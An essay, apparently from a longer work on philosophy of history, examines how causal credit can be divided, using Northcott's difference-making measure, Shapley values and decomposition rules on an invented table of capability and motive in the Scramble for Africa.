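To show that a common unit isn't sufficient for dividing credit, Northcott imagines two chemicals in a pool on the early Earth that will react only if they receive enough energy. Two lightning bolts, one larger than the other, strike at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start the reaction alone, but together they do. Both bolts supply energy, so they have a common unit if anything does, but Northcott denies that the larger one deserves more credit. The reaction either happens or it doesn't, and neither bolt alone would have produced any of it.

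In his other example, a small dog on a heath starts back towards its owner when he calls, and at the same moment a huge gust blows it in the same direction. The call works through the dog's brain and the gust pushes its body, so the two causes seem to have no common unit. We can still compare them by asking how far the dog would have moved without the call and how far without the gust.

Northcott concludes that what matters is separability, which requires that at least one of the causes could produce some of the effect on its own. Gravity and electricity meet this condition, as do the call and the gust, but genes and environment do not. He adds that causes that fail the condition may still be comparable at particular levels. For example, nobody can speak without both a brain and vocal cords, but a major stroke may reduce someone's speech far more than hoarseness does.

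The dog is a weaker counterexample than the lightning. Northcott measures a cause's strength by the difference it makes, and Sober never denied that differences can be compared without a common unit. The dog's movement also seems to have countable parts. If the dog runs 6 metres and the wind blows it another 4, both causes contribute metres. Northcott replies that any two causes of the same effect share a unit in this sense, and that even force may be measurable only through effects such as acceleration. But genes and food both affect Jane's height in centimetres, and that doesn't help us divide her height between them. We can divide the dog's movement because each cause produces its own metres, which is much what Sober wanted from the height particles. Northcott himself says that the particles would help only if they had separable effects on height.

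Separability isn't enough to assign shares, either. In the original Scramble table, a change in capability or motive alone can produce some of the increase, but separability provides no rule for dividing the 20 units that need both changes. We can still say that motive alone does more than capability alone, but not what share of the whole increase belongs to each.

The lightning example shows that a common unit does not settle everything, because we can divide the energy into shares but not the reaction. Northcott notes that the same bolts might well differ in strength if we asked instead about the voltage they induce in a wire. So we need to specify which effect we mean before we ask about shares, and this matters a good deal for conquest.

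### Could money be the common unit?

Sober, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright and the philosopher Andrew Levine applied these questions to history in a 1992 book on Marxism. Among other things, they considered what it means to call one cause of historical change more important than another. Foley (1996), in *Reconstructing Marxism Review*, reports their conclusion that the relative importance of causes is a purely quantitative problem. If so, historians need a quantity for comparing causes, and for capability and motive the obvious candidate is money. Better weapons and medicine make a conquest cheaper, and a stronger motive makes it worth more to the conqueror.

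Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use money in this way for a different kind of case in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. A company goes bankrupt through the negligence of two directors, one of whom lost it a million dollars and the other a hundred thousand. Baron and colleagues think we can say that the first director caused more of the losses, instead of saying that the first was more of a cause of the bankruptcy. This gives us a basis for dividing liability without supposing that causation comes in degrees. They admit that this works only when the effect has an amount. If two people cause a third person's death, it seems wrong to say that one of them caused more of it.

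Neither they nor Sober apply this idea to Africa, and the figures below are invented. Suppose a European government conquers a kingdom if the value it places on conquest exceeds the cost. At first the value is 50 and the cost is 100. Then a stronger motive raises the value to 70, and new capability cuts the cost to 60.

| Invented case | Value | Cost | Net value | Conquest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
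| Neither changes | 50 | 100 | −50 | No |
| Only capability changes | 50 | 60 | −10 | No |
| Only motive changes | 70 | 100 | −30 | No |
| Both change | 70 | 60 | 10 | Yes |

The net value rises by 60, from −50 to 10. Capability contributes 40 of this, or two thirds, and motive contributes 20, or one third, whichever change comes first. The conquest itself has no such shares, because it would not have happened without both changes. Like the larger lightning bolt, capability supplied more of what was needed but did not produce more of the conquest.

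The shares of the margin can even mislead us about the event. Suppose the value had risen to 110. The net value would then have risen by 100, with 40 still coming from capability. But the government would have conquered the kingdom even at the old cost of 100, so capability would have had 40 percent of the margin and made no difference to whether the conquest happened. The margin is more useful for judging how close the decision was. In the original example, the government would have stayed out if the cost had fallen by 30 rather than 40, or if the value had risen by 10 rather than 20.

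These shares are also less local than the particle's. The value of 70 and the cost of 60 are facts about the conquest, but the 40 and the 20 depend on the date we start from. If we start from a later date, when the cost had already fallen to 80 and the value was still 50, capability and motive each contribute 20. For gravity, the natural starting point is no gravity. But an army with no means of conquest couldn't conquer anything at any price, so the cost of conquest has no natural starting point. Measuring in money therefore gives us shares of a change between two dates rather than shares of the outcome.

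Statisticians are still trying to divide responsibility for events that either happen or don't. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing responsibility between two risk factors after an outcome has occurred, based on what would have happened otherwise. In the conquest example, if we know the value and the cost exactly, this reasoning treats the two changes alike, because removing either one prevents the conquest.

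If we are unsure of the value and the cost, the changes no longer look alike. *Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott 2008) holds that for an event of this kind we should ask how much each cause changed its probability. Suppose that accidents, such as a change of minister or a bad harvest, shift the net value by up to 40 in either direction, with every shift in that range equally likely. With neither change, conquest is impossible. New capability alone gives it a probability of 37.5 percent, the stronger motive alone gives it 12.5 percent, and both together give it 62.5 percent. The separate effects add up to 50 points, and the other 12.5 appear only when both changes occur. So capability and motive interact in their effect on the probability of conquest, even though they are perfectly additive in money.

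The same arithmetic applies to a continent if the accidents are differences between kingdoms. Then 37.5 percent of kingdoms fall with new capability alone, 12.5 percent with the stronger motive alone, and 62.5 percent with both together. This is one way to get a table like the invented one for the Scramble.

Real probabilities of this sort are hard to obtain. Northcott gives the example of his own chance of developing cancer, which is low if he counts himself among thin people with healthy habits and high if he counts himself among men with a family history of the disease. Historians face the same difficulty when they decide which other situations resemble the one they are studying. Northcott thinks they can still estimate the probabilities to some extent, and he points out that biologists routinely rely on similar ones.

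### What money leaves out

The money proposal assumes that every motive has a price. It works better for a trading company that expects a certain profit from a stretch of river than for missionaries or ministers who care about national prestige. A minister may also want a territory mainly because a rival wants it, and then its value to him changes with every move the rival makes. The people who gained from a conquest didn't always pay for it, so it isn't clear whose valuation should count. The cost is also hard to state in money, because quinine saved lives as well as money and someone would have to put a price on those lives.

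Baron and colleagues make a related point about their own article. One of its authors may have had the idea, another may have put in the most hours, and a third may have written most of the words. If somebody asks who contributed most, Baron and colleagues reply that we need to know "contributed more what?" Historians could likewise rank causes separately by pounds, lives and prestige, and then try to combine the rankings. Baron and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well, citing a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It says that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of the conditions are that a cause ahead on every scale should be ahead overall, and that no single scale should always decide the result.

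Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three things to rank, so it doesn't rule out a method for comparing just capability and motive. We could count the scales on which each is ahead, but the result might depend on whether we treated prestige and glory as one scale or two. A common unit would avoid this difficulty, because we would know by how much one cause exceeds the other on each scale and could add up the differences.

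The hardest problem is evidence, because governments kept accounts of what they spent but not of how much they wanted an empire. Historians may therefore have to infer the motive from the spending. Suppose they know that a government refused to conquer a kingdom when it would have cost 100 and conquered it when it cost 60. If the government acted on value and cost, it valued the conquest at no more than 100 at first and more than 60 later. The accounts would be the same whether that value rose from 50 to 70, as in the example, stayed at 80, or fell from 90 to 65. In the second case, capability supplied the whole rise in net value. In the third, the motive weakened even as the conquest became worthwhile.

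Historians could narrow the range if the government had several kingdoms to choose from at about the same time. If it took those that cost 65 and left those that cost 75, the value lay between the two. But this works only if the government wanted all of them about equally, and rivalry with other powers would make some kingdoms far more desirable than others.

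## Can causes be ranked by how much difference each one made?

We can say how much shorter a cannonball's flight would have been at half the speed, even though we can't say how many metres of the flight came from its speed. Northcott bases a general measure of causal strength on comparisons like this. Sober had concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways, but Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that a single definition covers both particles in physics and plants in biology, because in each case the strength of a cause is the difference it made.

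### The measure

Northcott writes the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the level of the effect, or its probability if the effect either happens or doesn't. C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is its baseline, and W stands for the background conditions, including the other causes. The background must be the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment. We can't tell how much a kick accelerated a ball by comparing it with an unkicked ball if a gust of wind hit only one of them.

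The second term describes something that did not happen, so historians have to estimate it, and raw comparisons can mislead them. In London's cholera epidemic of 1849, people on higher ground caught the disease less often, but mostly because the water was dirtier lower down. A fair test of altitude would compare high and low districts with equally dirty water. Historians of Africa face the same problem. If governments sent their best weapons to the regions they most wanted, then the regions that faced the best weapons lost more land partly because governments wanted them more.

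A cause's strength holds only for a particular effect, baseline and background. Northcott gives the example of the sanctions against Iraq before 2003. Someone who asks how many children the sanctions killed could be comparing them with no sanctions, milder sanctions, development aid or military action, and each comparison may give a different number. The choice of comparison depends on the asker's interests and often on their values. But once they have fixed the effect and the baseline, the answer is no longer up to them. Northcott likens strength to a compass bearing or a relative velocity, which depends on a reference point but is not a matter of opinion.

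This defence makes each strength objective, but it leaves much of the ranking to whoever chooses the baselines. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, illustrates this with an invented farm that grows three breeds of plant with three fertilizers, all equally common. The causes are additive, and the average plant is 50 units tall. Giving the best fertilizer to half the plants instead of a third raises the average by 7.5 units, while giving it to 40 percent raises it by 3. Growing the best breed as two thirds of the plants instead of a third adds 2.5, and growing only that breed adds 5.

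A farmer who can afford either the larger change of fertilizer or the smaller change of breed should buy the fertilizer, which adds 7.5 units rather than 2.5. If the choice is between the smaller change of fertilizer and the complete change of breed, the breed is better, adding 5 units rather than 3. An analysis of variance would rank fertilizer far ahead in both cases. Interaction doesn't explain the reversal, because fertilizer and breed don't interact on this farm.

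Northcott also uses the measure to question the view, which Lewontin shared with most of his critics, that nobody can assign responsibility for one plant's height to its genes and its environment. If the baselines are no genes and no environment, each cause gets credit for the plant's whole height, so they tie. With ordinary baselines, such as another breed and another fertilizer, one cause may well make more difference than the other. This contradicts Lewontin less than it seems to, because Northcott doesn't split the height between the causes, which is what Lewontin said couldn't be done.

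### Three causes of a Nazi government

Northcott tests the measure on causes that interact strongly. He supposes, for illustration, that the probability of a Nazi government in Germany was 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism. Without the unemployment it would have been 0.1, without the charisma 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism 0.3, so the strengths of the three causes are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These strengths can be calculated despite the interaction, although any one cause alone would have given a probability of only 0.05. They add up to 1.8, more than twice the probability they are meant to explain.

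The philosopher Stephen Turner worried that in cases like this the result depends on the order in which we remove the causes. In Northcott's own figures, removing unemployment first lowers the probability by 0.7, and then removing anti-Semitism lowers it by only another 0.05. Removing anti-Semitism first lowers it by 0.5, and then removing unemployment lowers it by another 0.25. Unemployment is the stronger cause in the first order and anti-Semitism in the second, and the choice of order seems arbitrary.

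Northcott answers that a cause has many strengths, one for each background. Unemployment is a strong cause where there is also anti-Semitism and a weak one where there isn't, and the same holds for anti-Semitism with and without unemployment. Neither cause has to be counted first. Germany had both, so the strengths that apply there are 0.7 and 0.5.

The reply works, but it has a drawback. The falls from Turner's successive removals always add up to 0.75, the total fall from removing both causes, so the part of the fall that depends on both has to go to one of them. Northcott counts that part for each cause, so the strengths he assigns can't be parts of a whole.

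### Waterloo

At the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, the British fought Napoleon's army to a standstill before the Prussians arrived. Northcott assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have won alone. Napoleon would not have been defeated without the British, and the same is true of the Prussians, so each has a causal strength of 1. These strengths would be the same even if the British had ten times as many men.

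Soldiers are a common unit, so this case supports Northcott's claim that a common unit doesn't settle which cause is stronger. The British would have the higher strength if the effect were the number of French soldiers killed, but the Prussians would if it were the allied army's command of German.

Any two causes will tie in this way if each was necessary for a yes-or-no outcome that was certain given both, which limits how far causes can be ranked. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott 2012) makes a related criticism of social scientists who explain revolutions and democracies entirely by necessary and sufficient conditions, a method that can give a cause only full strength or none. If technology and motive were each necessary for the conquest of Africa, they tie as well. To rank them, a historian must ask about an amount, such as territory or cost, or about a probability.

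A cause may also be credited with no difference because another would have replaced it. Northcott's 2006 article discusses an example of Sober's in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody firing, but none compared with Watson firing. Rivalry between European powers may have produced many such cases in Africa. If Britain would have annexed a territory that France took, French ambition made little difference to whether Europeans ruled it, but a great deal to whether the rulers were French.

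### Why importance is not necessity

Some philosophers of history have tied a cause's importance to whether it was necessary. Raymond Martin proposed in 1989 that A is a more important cause than B if removing A would have changed events more than removing B, and either A was necessary or B was not. The second condition means that an unnecessary cause can never be more important than a necessary one.

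Northcott rejects the condition. He supposes that the September 11 attacks could not have happened unless the CIA had funded Osama bin Laden's network in the 1980s. The funding would then be necessary, but it may have raised the probability of the attacks only from 0 to 0.1, which would give it a strength of 0.1. A later cause that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would have a strength of 0.8, even though the attacks could have happened without it.

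The example depends on timing because Northcott measures each cause against the background when it occurred, before any later causes had acted. If two causes are present together and we hold each fixed while removing the other, a necessary cause can't rank below the other cause, because removing it reduces the probability of the outcome to zero. So the example refutes Martin's condition only for causes that act at different times. Headrick reports that scholars accept technology as necessary for the New Imperialism, but we can't infer from this how technology ranks against ambitions that came later.

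### The Scramble table

In the invented table of the Scramble, the territory taken rises from 10 units to 60 when both changes occur. We can remove each change in turn while keeping the other.

| Cause removed (invented figures) | Territory taken without it | Difference made | As a percentage of the rise of 50 | As a percentage of all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | 30 | 30 | 60% | 50% |
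| New motive | 20 | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| Sum | | 70 | 140% | 117% |

Motive ranks above capability, and we know by how much, which we couldn't learn from knowing only that both were necessary. But the differences add up to 140 percent of the rise, because the 20 units that need both changes are counted for both capability and motive. Northcott's relative version of the measure divides each difference by the whole effect instead of the rise, which lowers the percentages but doesn't make them add up to 100.

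Northcott doesn't regard the excess as an error. His 2012 chapter gives a fictional table of earnings with the same pattern. Going to college adds 4 units for white people and 1 for black people, and for a white graduate who earns 7 units, education and race each make a difference of 4. He says it is a mistake to imagine "a fixed pie of causal credit" that the causes must divide.

One might instead credit each cause only with what it achieves alone and assign the rest to their interaction. In the Scramble table, that would be 10 units for capability, 20 for motive and 20 for the two together. Northcott objects that the size of the joint share would depend on which causes we choose to list. Suppose that, with the old motive, rifles and quinine are each useless without the other. If a historian lists them separately, neither achieves anything alone, so capability's 10 units move into the joint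 share, which grows to 30. Other rules force the parts to add up, but they too need some way to allocate the joint units.

The ranking can reverse depending on which change came first. Suppose the new capability came first, when a change of motive was still very unlikely. Measured against the background at that time, capability added about 10 units, and the new motive later added 40. If the new motive came first, when the new capability was still very unlikely, motive added about 20 units and capability later added 30. In both cases, the joint units go to the change that came second. This is Turner's problem of order again, except that the dates determine the order, so the historian doesn't have to choose it. Even the dates may not give one order for capability as a whole, since Europeans had steamboats and quinine before 1880 but acquired their best guns later.

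The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose we compare the new capability with that of a much earlier period. With that earlier capability and the new motive, Europeans would have taken only 15 units. Capability then makes a difference of 45 units and outranks motive, which still makes a difference of 40.

### Which fact needs explaining?

Two historians may rank the same causes differently because they are explaining different facts about one event. Northcott illustrates this in a 2012 chapter with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Bad weather would have postponed the attack, and if Japan's government had been willing to surrender, the attack would probably have seemed unnecessary, so the fine weather and Japan's reluctance to surrender both made a large difference. But the weather explains why the bomb fell that day rather than later that week, while Japan's reluctance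 explains why it fell in 1945 rather than years later or never.

Northcott therefore adds a second measure, which requires naming an alternative to what happened. The score is the probability of the actual event given the actual cause, plus the probability of the named alternative given the cause at its baseline. The highest score is 2, and an irrelevant cause usually scores 1. If the alternative is a bombing a few days later, he suggests a score of 1.9 for the weather and 1.1 for Japan's attitude. If the alternative is a first bombing in some later year, Japan's attitude scores higher.

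An old argument for putting capability first is that it determines what is possible, while motive only selects among the possibilities. Northcott considers a version about Marxist accounts of politics, adapted from Sober, Wright and Levine. In it, a government could choose among 30 policies, 5 of them radical, but capitalists' threat of an investment strike rules out the radical ones. The threat explains why the government did not adopt a radical policy. The choice of minister may explain why it adopted this conventional policy rather than one of the other 24. Which cause is more important depends on which alternative the adopted policy is compared with.

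A historian who asks why Europeans ruled the interior of a region rather than only its coast may find that capability matters most, while one who asks why one power annexed the region and an equally well-armed power did not will probably look to motive. The two need not disagree, because they are answering different questions.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Northcott speaks of the strength of a cause, but many philosophers doubt that causes have strengths. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, takes a middle position. He thinks causation is all or nothing, but that several causes can contribute to different degrees when they produce an effect together. He compares causing an effect to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around one, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but if her arms are longer, she contributed more to surrounding it.

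Kaiserman distinguishes this kind of contribution from the difference a cause made. He imagines a company committee with four members. The chair has two votes, the others have one each, and all of them vote against replacing some old equipment, which later injures an employee. Three votes would have been enough to block the replacement, so no single member's vote made a difference. Northcott's measure, with the other votes held fixed, therefore gives every member zero. Still, Kaiserman thinks the chair contributed more than the others.

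His formula compares how close each cause came to guaranteeing the effect alone. If A and B together caused E, then

A's contribution = P(E | A) / [P(E | A) + P(E | B)]

where P(E | A) is the probability of E given A. Suppose each committee member was equally likely to vote either way. The injury then has a probability of 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given any other member's. The chair and one other member have enough votes to block the new equipment, and within that pair the chair's contribution is 0.58 and the other member's is 0.42.

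These contributions always add up to 1 because Kaiserman divides by the total. They are an odd kind of share because they depend on how likely each change was. Suppose a conquest happens only if capability improves and motive strengthens, and that these changes had independent chances of 50 percent and 90 percent respectively. The probability of conquest is then 0.9 given the new capability and 0.5 given the new motive, so capability contributes 64 percent and motive 36 percent. If the two chances were swapped, the contributions would be swapped too, even though the conquest would still need both changes.

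Kaiserman accepts that contributions depend on what we take for granted. A driver's drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to a crash if the only other cause we list is a rainstorm, but much less if we add the tyres and the slope of the road. He also points out a fault in the formula as it stands. If one committee member tends to vote for motions in winter and the others in summer, the formula gives that member's vote a smaller contribution than a colleague's equal vote.

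The philosopher Carolina Sartorio denies even that contributions come in degrees. *More of a Cause?* (Sartorio 2020) responds to writers on the ethics of war, some of whom argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. She thinks there are two equally plausible ways to measure a contribution, by how close the cause comes to being sufficient for the effect or by how close it comes to being necessary.

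In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, an article summary, Sartorio imagines a dish made with a lot of black beans, which any other beans could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which no other herb could have replaced without changing the taste. The beans contribute more if we go by sufficiency, but the cilantro contributes more if we go by necessity. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide between them and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

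Kaiserman's formula measures something like closeness to sufficiency, and Northcott's measure, which is based on what is lost without a cause, is nearer to necessity. The two criteria can't conflict in the Scramble table. Motive alone gives Europeans 30 units and capability alone gives them 20, so motive comes closer to sufficiency. Motive also comes closer to necessity, because removing it leaves 20 units, while removing capability leaves 30. The criteria will agree in any table with two causes at two levels each. They can conflict only when something more is involved, such as other beans in the pantry or a rival power waiting to annex the same land.

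Baron and colleagues side with Sartorio. They prefer to compare amounts of loss, as with the two negligent directors, and they argue that "causation by degree" does not refer to any single thing. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, replies to Sartorio with everyday comparisons, such as whether moonshine was more a cause of someone's drunkenness than light beer.

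The fullest reply is *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026), which draws on psychology experiments. These show that people readily rate causes by degree, and that their ratings follow regular patterns on different scales. If someone needs both a six on a die and heads on a coin to win a prize, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. The ratings reflect more than how sure people are. For example, when several businesses had dumped waste, some participants were completely confident that one of them was a weak cause of the contamination.

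When two events are both needed for an outcome, people give more credit to the less probable one, and when either would have been enough, they give more credit to the more probable one. This is good evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show that there is a single quantity for them to judge. Illari and colleagues can accept this, because their main claim is that degrees don't have to be unique to be useful. A British government map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors, and nobody could act on it without some idea of which matter most. Nutritionists disagree about how to score a diet but agree that poor diets cause chronic disease.

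This dispute matters less than it may seem, at least for historians. Kaiserman denies that causation comes in degrees but says that difference-making certainly does, so he could accept the differences of 30 and 40 units in the Scramble table. Sartorio's doubts matter more to anyone who hopes to use those figures to assign blame. Illari and colleagues agree with her that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

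## Can a rule divide the joint effect?

In the Scramble table, the differences made by capability and motive add up to 140 percent of the rise, because each includes the 20 units of territory that needed both changes. If we had a rule for dividing those 20 units, we could give the two causes shares that add up to 100 percent. Economists and statisticians have several such rules, which they use to study topics such as the gap between men's and women's wages.

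Each rule below divides only the 50-unit rise in territory, from 10 units under the old capability and motive to 60 under the new ones. Changing capability alone brings the territory to 20, and changing motive alone brings it to 30.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to change one cause at a time and credit each with the rise that follows. The joint units go to whichever cause changes second, just as they did when historical dates fixed the order. Capability therefore gets 20 percent of the rise if it changes first and 60 percent if it changes second. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) warn economists that the order affects the shares, and they praise two researchers who reported their results under several orders.

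Another rule treats the joint effect as a separate term. Economists call this the threefold Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, whose 1973 articles made the method popular. Suppose women have 10 years of schooling on average and earn 2 units for each year, while men have 12 years and earn 3. Women then earn 20 and men earn 36, a gap of 16. Women would earn 4 more with men's schooling and 10 more with men's rate of pay. The remaining 2 units of the gap exist because men have both the extra schooling and the higher rate.

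The Scramble table has the same form if we treat capability as doubling from 1 to 2 and motive as raising the territory taken per unit of capability from 10 to 30. The rule then assigns 20 percent of the rise in territory to capability, 40 percent to motive and 40 percent to their interaction, which is the split Northcott objected to.

Those figures start from the old levels. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, also sets out the reverse calculation, which starts from the other group. In the Scramble table, this means starting from 60 and taking each change away separately. The losses are 30 and 40 units, as on Northcott's measure, so the interaction must be minus 20 for the total to be 50. The interaction is therefore 40 percent of the rise if we start from the old levels and minus 40 percent if we start from the new ones.

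The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn by cooperating. We imagine the players joining one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average this over every possible order. For two causes there are only two orders:

Capability = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

Motive = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

So capability gets 40 percent of the rise and motive gets 60 percent. With two causes, the Shapley value always gives each cause its effect alone plus half of the joint effect. Economists who study wages have reached the same answer another way. To measure how much of the wage gap between men and women comes from schooling, they need a fair rate of pay, and Jann describes several ways to choose one. One is to average the men's rate and the women's rate. Averaging in the same way in the Scramble table gives 20 units to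 capability and 30 to motive.

The last rule divides the rise in the logarithm of the territory, because the doubling from new capability and the tripling from new motive add on that scale. Going from 10 to 60 units takes about 2.58 doublings. Capability supplied 1 of them, or 38.7 percent (log 2 ÷ log 6), and motive supplied the other 1.58, or 61.3 percent. Nothing is left over because the invented effects multiply exactly. If Europeans had taken 70 units with both changes, about 8 percent of the rise in the logarithm would have been left over.

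| Rule | Capability | Motive | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, capability first | 20% | 80% | none |
| One at a time, motive first | 60% | 40% | none |
| Threefold, from the old levels | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Threefold, from the new levels | 60% | 80% | −40% |
| Shapley value | 40% | 60% | none |
| Logarithms | 38.7% | 61.3% | none |

Capability's share ranges from 20 to 60 percent depending on the rule, although every rule uses the same four numbers. Motive gets the larger share except when it changes first. The Shapley value ranks the two causes the same way Northcott's measure did. Motive's Shapley amount exceeds capability's by 10 units. The amounts they achieve alone (20 and 10) and the differences they made (40 and 30) also differ by 10, and with two causes these gaps are always equal.

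Like Northcott's measure, the Shapley value depends on the baseline. Suppose we start from a much earlier level of capability. At that level, Europeans would have taken 5 units under the old motive and 15 under the new one. Capability then gets 55 percent of the rise and motive gets 45 percent.

### What singles out the Shapley value

Many researchers prefer the Shapley value to the other rules because of a theorem. Audoly and colleagues list four conditions that only this rule meets, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states them formally:

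- The amounts add up to the whole.
- A cause that never changes the outcome, whatever the other causes are doing, gets nothing.
- Two causes that have the same effect in every combination get the same amount.
- The rule is linear. If we add two outcomes together, each cause's amount for the total is the sum of its amounts for the two.

The condition about idle causes comes closest to being a fact about causation. Whether a cause ever changes the outcome doesn't depend on how we assign shares, and it would be strange to credit part of a conquest to something that made no difference under any circumstances.

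Lewontin and Northcott deny the condition that the amounts add up. Northcott thinks there is no fixed amount of credit to hand out, so he would reject the theorem at its first step. The theorem shows that if a joint effect has shares meeting these conditions, they must be the Shapley shares, but it can't show that the effect has shares.

Without linearity, other rules can meet the remaining three conditions. One divides the joint units in proportion to what each cause achieves alone. In the Scramble table, capability achieves 10 units alone and motive achieves 20, so capability would get a third of the total, or 16.7 units.

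The proportional rule can give a different answer when we combine regions before applying it. Suppose that in a second region capability alone adds 20 units, motive alone adds 10, and there is no joint effect. Capability gets 20 units there, which, added to its 16.7 from the first region, makes 36.7. But if we combine the regions first, each cause alone adds 30 units and the joint effect is 20, so the rule gives capability half of 80, which is 40. A historian of territory has good reason to dislike this, because the land in two regions adds up to the land in both. The reason is weaker for outcomes that don't add, such as whether an empire collapsed.

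Equal treatment is the condition that matters most when causes interact. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) argues for relaxing it when some players should come before others. The paper cites a result by the game theorist Robert Weber, who replaced equal treatment with a weaker condition, roughly that nobody gets a negative amount if adding players never lowers the total. He found that the rules that then qualify are those that average over the orders, with any weights. The Shapley value is the special case where all orders count equally.

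Under Weber's conditions, capability's share in the Scramble table can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. A historian who believed that the new motive probably came first could give that order more weight. Equal weights are reasonable for someone with no view about the order, but they then reflect a lack of information rather than a finding about capability and motive.

Shapley was dividing payoffs. A fair rule makes sense for business partners, who have to split the profit and each have some claim to equal treatment. Capability and motive have no such claim, and nobody has to divide an outcome between them. The Shapley value is more useful when people do have to divide something, such as the cost of cleaning a river that two factories polluted.

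### When neither cause does anything alone

The rules disagree most when neither cause has any effect without the other. Suppose Europeans take nothing with the old capability and motive, nothing if only one changes, and 60 units if both change. Changing one cause at a time assigns 100 percent to whichever changes last. The threefold rule assigns 100 percent to the interaction. The logarithmic rule can't be applied directly because zero has no logarithm. If we replace each zero with 1, the whole rise in the logarithm comes from the interaction.

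The Shapley value gives each cause 50 percent, as it would for any two causes that combine like this, including the match and the oxygen. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins work without the other. We can assign half of the cure to each without knowing anything about drugs or proteins, which suggests that the halves don't tell us anything about them.

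Very different causes can also produce the same Shapley amounts, as these invented cases show.

| How the causes combine | Neither | Capability only | Motive only | Both | Shapley amounts | Territory saved by removing capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 and 30 | 60 |
| Additive | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 and 30 | 30 |
| Either enough | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 and 30 | 0 |

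An African ruler who kept modern rifles out of European hands would have saved everything in the first case and nothing in the last. Someone who knew only that capability's share was 50 percent couldn't have predicted which would happen.

Like the separate joint share that Northcott rejected, the Shapley shares change with the list of causes. If rifles, quinine and the new motive are all needed, and we list them separately, each gets a third. Capability now has two thirds, only because we split it into two items. Economists can avoid this by treating some causes as a group, an extension that Audoly and colleagues credit to Guillermo Owen. Rifles and quinine together then get half, as capability did when it was a single item. But somebody has to decide what belongs in a group, and a historian more interested in ambition could just as well split motive into profit and prestige.

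### Does interaction depend on the scale?

The logarithmic rule works on the Scramble table because effects that interact when we add them may not interact when we multiply them. This has caused disputes. In 1978 George Brown and Tirril Harris published data on how the risk of depression varied with stressful events and problems with intimacy. The risk was 1 percent with neither, 3 percent with intimacy problems alone, 10 percent with stressful events alone and 32 percent with both. If the two effects added, the last figure would be 12 percent, so they concluded that the causes interacted.

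Christopher Tennant and Paul Bebbington reanalysed the same data by comparing ratios and found no interaction. Intimacy problems multiplied the risk by 3 and stressful events multiplied it by 10, which predicts a risk of 30 percent for people with both, close to the observed 32 percent. Schwartz (2006), in *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction*, judges that both teams read the data correctly, given the assumptions built into their methods.

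VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two causes both affect an outcome and their effects add exactly, the effects can't also multiply exactly. Two such causes therefore always interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. They conclude that finding an interaction on some scale isn't very interesting, since it means only that both causes have an effect.

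Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. In the Scramble table, capability and motive interact in units of territory but not in logarithms. Lewontin's argument about single outcomes assumes that the causes interact, but he writes as if that were a fact about the causes alone.

Logarithms are only one way to remove the interaction. Any scale that keeps the outcomes in order will also remove it if the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 30 to 60. We could place 10, 20, 30 and 60 at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and capability would supply 40 percent of the rise. We could also place them at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and capability would supply 10 percent. By choosing the scale, we can give capability any share below one half. A larger table, with more levels of each cause, would rule out many of these scales, but we would still have to explain why anyone should care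 about shares of the rescaled outcome.

So the scale problem weakens Lewontin's premise but doesn't show that shares can be assigned. If interaction can vanish when we measure the outcome on a different scale, it can't be the whole reason shares are impossible, as Sober had already argued on other grounds. But someone who asks how much of Africa Europeans took because of their guns is asking about land. Capability and motive interact on that scale, and taking logarithms replaces the question with one about doublings of land.

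The scale also matters for decisions. VanderWeele and Knol describe a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 percent in people with one genotype and from 4 to 10 percent in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction if we compare ratios. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, so differences are more useful than ratios for deciding who should get a limited supply.

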